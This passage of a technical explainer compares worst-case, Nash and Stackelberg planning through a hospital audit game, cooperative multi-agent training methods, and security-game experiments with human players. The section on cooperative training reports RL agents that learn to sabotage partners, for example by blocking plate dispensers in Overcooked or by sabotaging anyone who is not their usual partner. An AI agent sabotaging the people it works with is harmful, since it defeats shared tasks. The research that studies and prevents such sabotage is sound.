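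| | Employee complies | Employee cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital audits | 2, 0 | 1, −3 |
| Hospital trusts | 3, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the hospital audits with probability p, its average return is 3 − p when the employee complies and 3p − 2 when the employee cheats.

### Three ways to solve it

As a robust MDP, the problem has one state where the hospital acts, two actions, and a next state that records whether the employee complied. If the uncertainty set allows any rate of cheating, nature always picks cheating, because the hospital's return from cheating, 3p − 2, is lower than its return from compliance, 3 − p, for every p. The hospital then does best by auditing every time, which guarantees a return of 1. But a self-interested employee who is certain to be audited complies, because cheating would lose them 3, and the hospital earns 2.

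If the two sides choose simultaneously, no pair of fixed choices is stable. An employee who expects an audit complies, but a hospital that expects compliance trusts, and an employee who expects trust cheats. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the general form of this game, which has exactly one Nash equilibrium, where each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two choices. If the hospital audits with probability p, cheating earns the employee (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p on average, which is zero when p = 1/4. The hospital is indifferent when the employee cheats a quarter of the time, and it then earns 1.75 on average.

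Harsher penalties don't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the penalty for getting caught were 6 instead of 3, the hospital would audit only one time in seven, the employee would still cheat a quarter of the time, and the hospital would still earn 1.75.

In the Stackelberg version, the hospital announces its audit rate p and sticks to it. The employee cheats if the rate is below a quarter and complies if it is above. Since the hospital earns 3 − p from a compliant employee, its best rate is a quarter, which earns 2.75. The audit rate and the employee's average payoff of zero are the same as in the Nash equilibrium. The hospital earns one point more only because the employee now always complies.

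The hospital has to commit to the odds of an audit without revealing which accesses it will audit. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that a leader gains nothing by randomizing if the follower sees the result before moving. If employees knew which accesses the hospital would audit, they would cheat on all the others, and the hospital could then do no better than audit everything, for a payoff of 2.

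When the hospital audits exactly a quarter of the time, the employee is indifferent, and the 2.75 figure assumes that an indifferent employee complies. Von Stengel defends this assumption by noting that the leader, here the hospital, can always break the tie. Auditing 26 percent of the time makes compliance strictly better for the employee and still earns the hospital 2.74.

### What if the employee's payoffs are different?

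Suppose cheating without being caught is really worth 1.5 to the employee, but the hospital still believes it is worth 1. At an audit rate of a quarter, cheating earns the employee 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.375 on average, so the employee cheats every time. The hospital expected 2.75 and gets −1.25, well below the worst-case plan's guarantee of 1.

The drop is so large because the best commitment is right at the point where the employee's behaviour changes. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that this is typical. If both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is almost certain to be either stable with no randomising, or randomised and unstable. Unstable means that the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off.

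Small errors in what employees observe can do the same damage. Suppose employees know their own payoffs but estimate the audit rate from 100 past accesses, and comply if they count at least 25 audits. When the true rate is 25 percent, they count fewer than 25 about 46 percent of the time, and the hospital's average return falls to about 0.9. Observing 10,000 accesses barely helps, because the estimate still falls below the true rate almost half the time. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) describes this as a general weakness of Stackelberg commitments and proposes moving the commitment away from the threshold at which employees switch to cheating. At an audit rate of 35 percent, only about 1 percent of employees would misjudge the rate badly enough to cheat, and the hospital would earn about 2.6.

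The hospital can treat uncertainty about payoffs in a similar way. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) gives each of the follower's payoffs a lower and an upper bound and plans for the worst values within those bounds. Suppose the hospital knows only that the gain from cheating, g, lies between 0.5 and 2. An employee stops gaining from cheating when the audit rate reaches g/(g + 3), which is 14 percent for the smallest gain and 40 percent for the largest. Auditing 40 percent of the time therefore guarantees the hospital 2.6 against any self-interested employee, again assuming that employees comply when indifferent. This is only 0.15 less than the 2.75 it could get if it knew the gain was 1.

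*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) makes the weaker assumption that the follower may pick any response within δ of the best one, for whatever reason. If the gain is 1, the hospital has to audit at a rate of (1 + δ)/4 to make cheating at least δ worse for the employee than not cheating, and it earns 2.75 − δ/4. An audit rate of 40 percent therefore also deters an employee who would give up almost 0.6 to cheat. If δ is above 3, even certain audits don't rule out cheating, and the hospital can guarantee itself only the worst-case payoff of 1.

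Some staff may cheat whatever the audit rate is. If they make up a share x of the staff and everyone else is self-interested, auditing 40 percent of the time earns 2.6 − 3.4x, while always auditing earns 2 − x. Always auditing is better when x is more than a quarter. No rate between 40 and 100 percent is better than both, because the return changes linearly with the audit rate over that range.

| Audit rate | Employee gains 1 by cheating | Employee gains 1.5 by cheating | Employee cheats regardless |
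|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 1 |

### What if the uncertainty set is too small?

The worst-case plan guaranteed 1 only because its uncertainty set allowed any rate of cheating. A hospital would probably build a smaller set from its records. Suppose it has been auditing heavily and estimates that employees cheat on between 5 and 20 percent of accesses. If the cheating rate is μ, auditing is worth 2 − μ and trusting is worth 3 − 5μ, so trusting is better whenever μ is below 25 percent.

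The robust plan for this set is never to audit, which is calculated to guarantee the hospital a payoff of at least 2. Once employees notice, they all cheat and the hospital earns −2, the lowest payoff in the game. This is worse than any outcome when the hospital was wrong about the employee's payoffs.

The hospital's records, like the survey of the robot's corridor, describe behaviour only under the old policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as part of the environment stops being correct when they are learning at the same time.

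Whether others react also affects where a planner should spend a limited budget. *Nature plays with dice* compares the best ways to defend a set of sites against chance events and against a hostile party. For chance events, the best policy concentrates resources on the sites where they have the most impact, while against a hostile party it spreads them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. A hospital that treats cheating as a random event could likewise put all its auditors on a few wards and leave the others open to cheating by anyone who notices.

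### What does the game-theoretic answer depend on?

The Stackelberg plan depends on a commitment that the hospital will be tempted to break, because auditing employees who are complying lowers its payoff from 3 to 2. Conitzer stresses that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see the commitment before moving. If employees suspect that the hospital is skipping audits, its announcement has no effect, and the game returns to the equilibrium worth 1.75.

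Von Stengel suggests that an inspector could use a roulette wheel or another randomising device with odds that others can verify. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, argue that leadership applies naturally to inspections because an inspector can announce a policy openly, whereas someone planning to break the rules can't. Publishing the policy also fits the computer security principle, cited in *Audit Games*, that a protection should still work when everyone knows how it operates. Bulinski and colleagues list systems based on these models that schedule airport security, air marshals, coast guard patrols and ticket inspections.

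Commitment can matter even more when audits are scarce. In one case of von Stengel's multi-stage game, an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and the other party wants to break the rules once. The violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 if the violation goes undetected; if it is detected, the violator loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. With or without commitment, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability 1/3. Commitment cuts the inspector's expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3, because the other party then follows the rules while an inspection remains.

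The Nash policy relies on the other side randomising at exactly the right rate. In the hospital's equilibrium, the employee gains nothing by cheating a quarter of the time rather than always or never. If catching a cheat were worth 2.5 to the hospital instead of 1, its Nash return and its security value would both be about 2.09, so the equilibrium would earn it no more on average than it could guarantee. To guarantee that amount, the hospital would have to audit 91 percent of the time, but the Nash policy would still audit only 25 percent of the time and would earn −0.875 if the employee always cheated.

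The original auditing game has only one Nash equilibrium, but adding a second employee can create another. Suppose the hospital has announced a 40 percent audit rate, but its auditor can follow up only one suspicious access at a time. An employee who cheats alone faces a 40 percent chance of an audit and loses 0.6 on average. If both cheat, each faces only a 20 percent chance and gains 0.2 on average. Both complying and both cheating are therefore equilibria. When both cheat, the hospital gets −1.4 from each employee. As in the corridor, the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium will occur.

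The robust MDP avoids this problem. Grand-Clément notes that when the model's optimal policies and worst-case kernels form equilibrium pairs, any of those policies is in equilibrium with any of those kernels. A planner that finds several optimal policies can therefore use any of them, whichever worst-case kernel nature chooses.

LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding Game Theory*, collects other standard objections:

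- **Unknown payoffs.** It is hard enough to write down one's own costs, and much harder to know someone else's.
- **Endless second-guessing.** The hospital may be unsure about the employee's payoffs, the employee may be unsure what the hospital believes about them, and so on without end.
- **One-off games.** An equilibrium with randomising promises a good average, but many games are played only once. In the hospital's Nash equilibrium, a single access ends in undetected cheating about 19 percent of the time, leaving the hospital with −2.
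- **Imperfect randomising.** People find it very difficult to act randomly, even if they want to.
- **Cautious opponents.** The other player may be using a worst-case plan too.

The last objection does not always matter. In the hospital example, a cautious employee complies, which is what the hospital wants. But in the corridor example, a cautious pedestrian pauses to let the robot pass while the cautious robot takes the detour, so the pedestrian waits unnecessarily.

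People also may not switch as abruptly as a best response requires. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found that compliance in a laboratory audit experiment changed less sharply than the model predicted.

For the hospital, the objection about commitment is more serious than the one about payoffs. It doesn't need to know the employee's payoffs exactly, since working with a range from 0.5 to 2 left it only 0.15 worse off. Commitment is harder to replace, because without it the hospital can't expect full compliance unless it audits every access.

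### How much data does each approach need?

A worst-case plan that allows any behaviour needs no data about the employee. Any less cautious plan requires evidence about how employees behave, and the hospital observes cheating only when it audits. Estimating a cheating rate of about 10 percent to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 900 random audits. If the hospital audits 25 percent of accesses, it needs roughly 3,600 accesses to reach that number.

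The game-theoretic plan depends on how much the employee gains from cheating and loses if caught. The hospital may know some of this without watching anyone, because it sets the penalty itself. If the planner has to learn payoffs by sampling them directly, Gan and colleagues show that about 1/ε² samples are enough to come within roughly ε of the best robust commitment, as long as the planner's return doesn't jump at the chosen level of robustness. Without that condition, the shortfall can stay large however many samples the planner takes.

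The hospital could also try different audit rates and see at which rate people stop cheating. If it knows that this critical rate is between 14 and 40 percent, it can halve the range with each trial by testing the midpoint. Five trials are enough to find the critical rate to within 1 percentage point if everyone has the same payoffs and responds perfectly. Employees could defeat this by complying at low audit rates during the trials and cheating once the hospital has settled on a low rate.

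Nguyen-Tang and Arora describe a method that works without known payoffs or a worst-case model, as long as people respond only to the current policy and always in the same way. The planner treats each policy as a separate option and gradually learns which one works best. If the hospital considers 21 audit rates, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, its average shortfall drops to about 0.25 after 8,400 accesses, ignoring constants. This works for an auditor with one decision to make, but a problem with many states has far too many policies to try.

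### Which is easier to compute?

Worst-case and Stackelberg plans are both easy to compute for a single decision with many possible actions. Conitzer explains that solving one linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solution methods, gives the worst-case plan. For a Stackelberg plan, the planner solves one linear program for each action the follower could take. Each program finds the planner's best commitment that makes that action a best response for the follower, and the planner chooses the best of these commitments.

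Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder. Even with two players who each make one decision, the problem is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them.

Stackelberg plans lose their advantage when there are many states. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) cites a proof that finding an exact Stackelberg plan is NP-hard in two-player Markov games without a fixed end, if the leader can commit to randomising at each stage.

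Rectangular robust MDPs remain tractable. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) analyses robust policy iteration, which alternates between finding the current policy's worst-case value and improving its actions. For sa-rectangular uncertainty sets defined by linear constraints, this method runs in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed.

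Two other papers give strongly polynomial algorithms for common uncertainty sets, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the size of the problem but not on how many digits the inputs have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sets that limit how far any single transition probability can move. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extended the result to several other kinds of set. They also showed how to write the whole robust problem as one linear program by encoding the successive steps of policy iteration.

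These results assume sa-rectangularity and a fixed discount factor. When an uncertainty set is only s-rectangular, the optimal value can be irrational even if all the inputs are rational, so a linear program with rational coefficients can't represent it exactly.

General-sum Markov games are much harder, even in restricted forms:

| Problem | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate stationary Nash equilibrium, two players taking turns, discount factor ½ | PPAD-hard | *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) |
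| Exact stationary Nash equilibrium, two players taking turns | PPAD-complete | *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) |
| Approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, two players, only one affecting the transitions | PPAD-complete | *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) |

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker solution in which a shared random signal recommends actions, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. It is easy to compute for a single decision, so the last result shows that the difficulty isn't limited to Nash equilibria. Adding players makes the problem harder. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* also constructs three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational numbers.

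Worst-case reasoning alone doesn't make a game easy to solve. Gan and colleagues prove that closely approximating their robust Stackelberg plan is NP-hard, even for a single decision. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) shows that finding a robust equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can be PPAD-hard when only the rewards are uncertain. Each player then prepares for its own worst case, so the payoffs they plan for no longer sum to zero.

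These results describe the hardest cases, and the hospital can solve its own game by hand. The robust MDP can also lose its advantage in larger problems if the uncertainty set isn't rectangular, for example because it reflects that someone who snoops on one ward will probably snoop on others.

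## What goes wrong when the other party is trying to help?

The hospital's employee sometimes gained by cheating, so it made sense for the hospital to plan for cheating. But suppose two robots have to carry a table together, and both are rewarded only if it arrives. Either one can ruin the job by refusing to lift. A robot that plans for the worst its partner could do always expects a refusal, so it expects to fail whatever it does and has no basis for choosing how to lift or steer.

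Reinforcement learning developers often make agents robust through adversarial training, in which one agent (the victim) learns to raise its reward while another (the adversary) learns to lower it. The adversary finds the victim's weaknesses, and the victim learns to fix them. In zero-sum games such as Go, agents get the same benefit by playing against copies of themselves. In a shared task, exploiting a partner's weakness lowers both sides' reward, so copies learn to avoid each other's weaknesses. The resulting agents often fail with unfamiliar partners.

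### Self-sabotage

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) use a small game to show why adversarial training fails in cooperative tasks. The victim picks a row of a table, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The victim should learn to cope with both C and D. But an adversary that simply minimises the victim's reward picks E every time. All the victim's policies then score −1, so training doesn't favour any of them. A robust planner whose uncertainty set included E would have the same problem, because every policy would have a worst-case score of −1.

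Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that the training objective makes an agent act against its own interests in the underlying game. Here the adversary also loses 1 by picking E, and either of its other actions would leave it better off whatever the victim did.

### Limiting the adversary to rational policies

Their remedy is called rationality-preserving policy optimisation. The adversary may use only policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner:

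min over π_adv of U(π_victim, π_adv), subject to π_adv ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

Here U is the victim's expected return, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to a partner who follows π′. Restricting the adversary to best responses rules out E. If the victim plays A, the adversary can still pick D, because D is the best response to a partner who plays B. The victim then gets 0, but it can improve by playing B more often. In the only equilibrium of the new training problem, the victim plays A and B equally often, which guarantees it 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

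In a zero-sum game, the constraint changes nothing. The policy that hurts the victim most is also the adversary's best response to the victim, so it satisfies the constraint with the victim's own policy as π′.

Checking the condition directly would mean searching through every partner the adversary could have. Lauffer and colleagues instead give the adversary a practice partner, called a manipulator, in a separate copy of the game. The adversary learns only to maximise its own reward with the manipulator. The manipulator tries to make the adversary do badly with the victim, but it can influence the adversary only by giving it something to respond to. Each round of training has four steps:

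1. A copy of the adversary takes one or more learning steps towards a best response to the manipulator.
2. The updated copy plays with the victim.
3. The manipulator adjusts its policy in the direction that would have lowered the victim's reward in that game. The algorithm finds this direction by differentiating through the copy's learning steps.
4. The real adversary takes a learning step towards a best response to the manipulator.

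In the small game, if the victim plays A, the manipulator plays B in the practice game. The adversary learns to answer with D, which gives the victim 0. The adversary also practises a little with the victim, so that it can't do badly merely because it hasn't met the victim before. Too much of this practice would leave the manipulator with no influence.

### Cooks who block the plates

Many of these experiments use Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks fill a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. One adversarial method used there, adversarial diversity, creates a varied set of training partners by training agents to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. The agents may score badly together simply because they refuse to cooperate, whereas the method assumes it is because their strategies differ.

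Lauffer and colleagues compared three versions in a small layout called the cramped room.

| Method | Score with itself | Score with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi, an earlier fix | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with the rationality constraint | 240 | 240 |

The low scores in the first two rows come from sabotage. The agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

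*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes how agents can learn a "handshake", a way to recognise their usual partner, and then sabotage everyone else. The CoMeDi training method tries to prevent this by making agents practise cooperating from situations that mix play with their usual partner and play with others. Loo and colleagues get a similar effect with less data by simulating those situations in a learned model of the environment.

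Lauffer and colleagues object that sabotage can be rewarded even in a single-move game, where there are no earlier moves by which to recognise a partner. In their example, an agent can lower its score with another agent from 0 to −1 by giving up 0.1 with its usual partner. A method that rewards low scores with other agents will favour that choice.

The score of 240 in the last row shows that the constraint stopped the sabotage. It also means the method found no incompatible strategies, and the researchers conclude that the cramped room has very little real diversity.

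Even there, a rational partner can cause serious trouble. A rational adversary cut the score of an agent trained only with copies of itself from 240 to 4.6. At the usual 20 points per soup, that is a drop from 12 soups per game to about one every four games. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary went the other way. Training can fix this weakness, but it can't teach a cook to work with a partner who blocks the plates.

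### Which agents survive an attack?

The same researchers used STORM, a game where two agents collect red and green coins. When the agents meet, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. In this version, neither agent can see where the other is.

The researchers trained agents in several ways and then attacked each one with three kinds of adversary. The first could do anything to lower the agent's reward. The other two had to be rational, and one minimised the agent's reward while the other maximised its regret. Regret here is how much better another agent could do with the same partner.

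| How the agent was trained | Reward in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack on reward | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, constrained | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret-based training, constrained | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
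| Adversarial diversity, constrained | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The unrestricted attack reduces every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins, so a good agent scores the same as a useless one. The agent learned nothing from ordinary adversarial training, but constrained adversarial training produced an agent that did well against both rational attacks.

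The last two rows show the risk of relying on a single test. Both agents scored 0.96 against the rational attack on reward, but the attack on regret exposed a serious weakness. Constrained adversarial diversity, which had worked well in the kitchen, was barely more robust here than training with copies.

The constraint also slows training. Constrained adversarial diversity took about three times as long as the ordinary version, and training needed large batches of data because estimates of the manipulator's influence were noisy. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training always reaches a rational policy.

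### What can a rational partner still do?

Requiring the other party's behaviour to be a best response to some partner is a weak constraint when interests partly conflict, because it excludes only behaviour that would make no sense with any partner. In the delivery robot's corridor, always walking on is a pedestrian's best response to a robot that always takes the detour. A rational adversary may therefore walk on even when the robot goes, and the robot's best guarantee is still 5.9.

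Lauffer and colleagues found something similar in the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to back down. With or without the constraint, the adversary never backed down and the victim learned to always back down.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROTATE* that even when both sides want the same thing, a partner can be a best response to somebody and still sabotage the task in situations that never come up with that person. They describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the session if anyone gets too close. It never stops with a partner who keeps clear, but with anyone else it may block the kitchen, after which a learner gets no reward no matter what it tries.

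### Replacing low reward with high regret

ROTATE, their training method, creates partners with whom the agent has high regret:

Regret(π, partner) = V(best response to partner, partner) − V(π, partner)

V is the expected return of the pair. In the small game, a partner who picks E causes no regret, because nobody could get more than −1 with them. If the victim plays A, a partner who picks D causes a regret of 1. An adversary that maximises regret therefore chooses D without any separate rule about rationality.

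Maximising regret can still produce an unhelpful partner. Suppose a partner can choose X, which gives each side 5 whatever the agent does, or Y, which gives each side 1 or 0 depending on the agent's action. The agent can't make a mistake under X, so its regret there is zero. An adversary that maximises regret therefore picks Y, where the agent can choose the wrong action, even though X is better for both sides.

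ROTATE therefore adds a competence bonus of λ times the return the partner could achieve with its own best response, where λ is a weight. In this example, the adversary does better by choosing X whenever λ is above 0.25.

To deal with partners like the robot chef, ROTATE also measures regret and competence from situations that arise partway through games with the agent. A chef that has stopped for good could achieve nothing from those situations with any partner, so it loses the bonus.

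Wang, Nativi and colleagues tested this in a five-round version of the small game where either side could choose sabotage, which carried a penalty of 1 and ended the game. Partners trained only on regret measured from the start of the game chose sabotage almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

They then tested agents in five Overcooked layouts and a foraging game, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners for each task. One comparison method used the same training loop but created partners that minimised the agent's reward.

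| Task | ROTATE | Reward-minimising partners |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging (percentage of food eaten) | 89.5 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 |

Worst-case training did best only in Asymmetric Advantages. There, each cook has a separate half of the kitchen with everything needed to make soup, and they share only the pots. A hostile partner can't do much harm, so the agent can still learn. In Forced Coordination and the foraging game, where an agent depends on its partner, worst-case training did worse than every other method tested.

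Very helpful partners weren't always the best teachers either. In Counter Circuit, agents did best with unfamiliar partners when the competence bonus was moderate.

The researchers used models trained to imitate recorded human players instead of human participants. ROTATE agents scored 61 to 87 percent of what these models scored with copies of themselves, compared with 25 to 80 percent for worst-case training. ROTATE takes a lot of computation because it trains a new partner and that partner's best response from scratch in every round. Errors in the best response can also bias the regret estimates.

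### Searching among plausible partners

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) limits the adversary differently. Its method, GOAT, first trains a generative model on 100,000 simulated games between cooperative agents. The model learns to summarise a player's style in 16 numbers and to reproduce that style from them.

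The researchers then freeze the model and let the adversary choose only the 16 numbers. The adversary searches for partners that score well with a copy of themselves but badly with the learning agent. Because it can't change the model, it can't produce new forms of sabotage.

Limiting the adversary to plausible partners wasn't enough. When it minimised reward instead of maximising regret, it kept choosing similar partners, including one that stood still in a corner. When paired with a model that imitated human players, the resulting agent did worse than GOAT.

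GOAT also had a test with real people. Forty participants recruited online each played six rounds, with a different agent in each round and in random order. The researchers used two difficult layouts:

- In the harder one, where cooks could make tomato or onion soup, GOAT scored 38 percent more than GAMMA, the previous best method.
- In Counter Circuit, the two methods weren't significantly different. The researchers suspect that both were close to the maximum score.

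GAMMA draws its partners at random from the same kind of generative model, so the gain in the harder layout suggests that practising with partners that are difficult for the agent helps. The reported p-value for that gain, about 10⁻¹⁶, is surprisingly small for 40 people, perhaps because the test treated several observations from the same person as independent.

The human participants never played with the agent trained on worst-case reward, so the evidence against that approach comes from imitation models. The generative model learned from simulated cooks, so it may miss human habits that none of them had. Chaudhary and colleagues say the method depends heavily on having enough data to train the model well.

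### Choosing the worst mix of partners

Minimising reward can work well if every available partner is reasonable. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) start with a fixed pool of partners and let nature choose how often the agent meets each one:

max over π of [ min over β of Σ_i β(i) · U(π, i) ]

U(π, i) is the agent's return with partner i, and β is the prior probability of meeting each partner. The setup assumes that the agent's choice of policy can affect the outcome with every partner in the pool. A partner who always picks E in the small game would violate this assumption.

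The researchers first tried a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine partners, including tit-for-tat and one that always defects. An agent trained on the worst prior for reward was guaranteed 3 points, compared with 2.26 for one trained on the worst prior for regret. But with some partners the reward-trained agent fell as much as 9 points short of the best possible score, while the regret-trained agent never fell more than 3.79 short. The reward-trained agent had practised so much with the constant defector that it never learned how to respond to cooperation.

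They then trained agents to play a cooking game with a pool of ten partners. These partners differed in how much they cared about others' rewards and how strongly they avoided losses. They tested the agents with a second pool created in the same way and with a set of standard test partners.

| Training mix | Average, new pool | Worst, new pool | Average, standard partners | Worst, standard partners |
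|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for reward | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Worst for regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| All partners equally often | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |

Here, training on worst-case reward beat training on regret, the opposite of the result with GOAT. One likely reason is that calculating regret requires a best response to every partner, and Villin and colleagues could only estimate those responses. The pool of partners may also matter, because all ten had learned to cook for reward, while GOAT's model could generate a partner that stood in a corner. The comparison used only three training runs per method.

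The researchers also prove that the guarantee carries over to new partners who behave similarly to those in the pool, but the bound can be very loose. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the bound allows the score to fall 11.25 points below the guaranteed 3, although scores can't go below zero. The agent's worst score with 512 similar partners was still 3.

### Preparing for people without an adversary

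Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, do without an adversary. They block some states in simulation, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner, and report that the resulting agents also work well with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds partners from known limits on human perception and movement. These partners behave somewhat like real players but vary less, and the trained agents have not yet been tested with people.

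Other agents adapt during the game. In a study for *CooT* (2025), 36 people each played 32 rounds with four agents. Half preferred the agent that adapted to its partner as they played, and participants often noticed it improving. For *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played a cooking game where players couldn't see everything. An agent that predicted its partner's intentions scored higher than the GOAT and GAMMA agents, and more people ranked it first.

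In these cooking games, the people and the agent wanted to deliver the same soups. Office workers may not care whether a robot's delivery arrives, and may just want the robot out of their way.

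## How do worst-case plans fare with real people?

Worst-case defences limit the damage human opponents can do, but their average payoff is usually lower than that of defences based on how people actually choose. Evidence on robots that share space with people is more limited, and some of it comes from simulated pedestrians.

The largest experiments use security games, in which an attacker learns the defender's guard schedule before choosing a target. Like the hospital audits, these are Stackelberg games, and they are simple enough for hundreds of people to play online.

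### Guarding eight gates

Los Angeles International Airport has eight terminals and too few guards to protect them all. Since 2007 its police have used a Stackelberg program to randomise their schedules. The program assumes that attackers work out which target is best for them and choose it. To test whether people do this, researchers turned the problem into a game.

The player attacks one of eight gates, three of which have guards. For each gate, the player sees the probability of a guard, the reward for getting in and the penalty for getting caught. In a published example, one gate has a guard 59 percent of the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3. Attacking it is worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points on average. The defender has separate payoffs at each gate, so a gate worth little to the attacker may be worth a lot to the defender.

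A defence is a set of eight guard probabilities that add up to three. The experiments mainly compared three ways to choose them:

- A maximin defence assumes that the attacker will pick whichever gate is worst for the defender. It is the solution to a robust MDP with a single decision and an uncertainty set that allows every response.
- A perfect-rationality defence assumes that the attacker will pick the gate with the highest expected payoff. It is the ordinary Stackelberg plan.
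- A quantal-response defence assumes that people choose better gates more often but not always.

In the quantal-response model, the probability of an attack on gate i is

q_i = exp(λ·U_i) / Σ_k exp(λ·U_k)

Here U_i is the attacker's expected payoff at gate i, and λ measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a best response. With λ = 0.55, an estimate from online players, attackers are about 1.7 times as likely to choose a gate whose expected payoff is one point higher.

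### When attackers don't pick the best gate

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) ran their main experiment with 178 engineering students at the University of Southern California. Each student played 14 games, starting with $8 and gaining or losing 15 cents per point. The researchers used four sets of payoffs and varied how much the students knew about the guards.

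In the first set of payoffs, the perfect-rationality defence had an expected payoff of 0.39 per game. But even when the students knew the exact guard probabilities, only 12.5 percent picked the gate it was designed for. The defence averaged −2.19, partly because it lost 5 when a student attacked its weakest gate. Maximin would have earned between −1.63 and −1 whichever gate the students chose, so it would have done better without any prediction of their choices.

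The third set of payoffs gave the opposite result. Unexpected choices did less harm there, and with fully informed students the perfect-rationality defence did significantly better than maximin. The fourth game was zero-sum, so the two defences were identical. An attacker's mistake can only help the defender in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game a mistake that barely lowers the attacker's payoff can greatly lower the defender's. A plan that assumes perfect play leaves the defender exposed to such mistakes.

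The same team tested a compromise called COBRA. It assumes that the attacker may choose any gate within 2.5 points of the attacker's best option, and it guards against the choice that would be worst for the defender. The robust Stackelberg plan with a margin of δ, described earlier, works the same way. One version of COBRA averaged −0.33 in the game where the plan that assumed perfect rationality had averaged −2.19.

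That version also allowed for people's tendency to assume that the guards are spread evenly when they know little about the schedule. With the second set of payoffs, when students knew nothing about the schedule, planning for this assumption raised the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.7. A maximin defence can't gain this way because it doesn't depend on what attackers believe.

### The price of a better worst case

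Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, ran a larger comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tested ten defences on seven sets of payoffs, with 80 to 91 players for each combination. On average, the quantal-response defences did significantly better than maximin on all seven sets and significantly better than the perfect-rationality defence on six.

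In all but one set of payoffs, maximin's lowest return against any player was higher than that of every other defence. Its returns also had the narrowest range in all but one set. Maximin's average is lower because it guards gates that few people want to attack, but a defender who can't survive a single disastrous breach might reasonably accept that.

One gate offered attackers a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, so COBRA's cutoff excluded an attack there as implausible, and COBRA guarded the gate at most 5 percent of the time. About a tenth of the players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time an attack succeeded. A robust planner can fail in the same way if its uncertainty set is too small.

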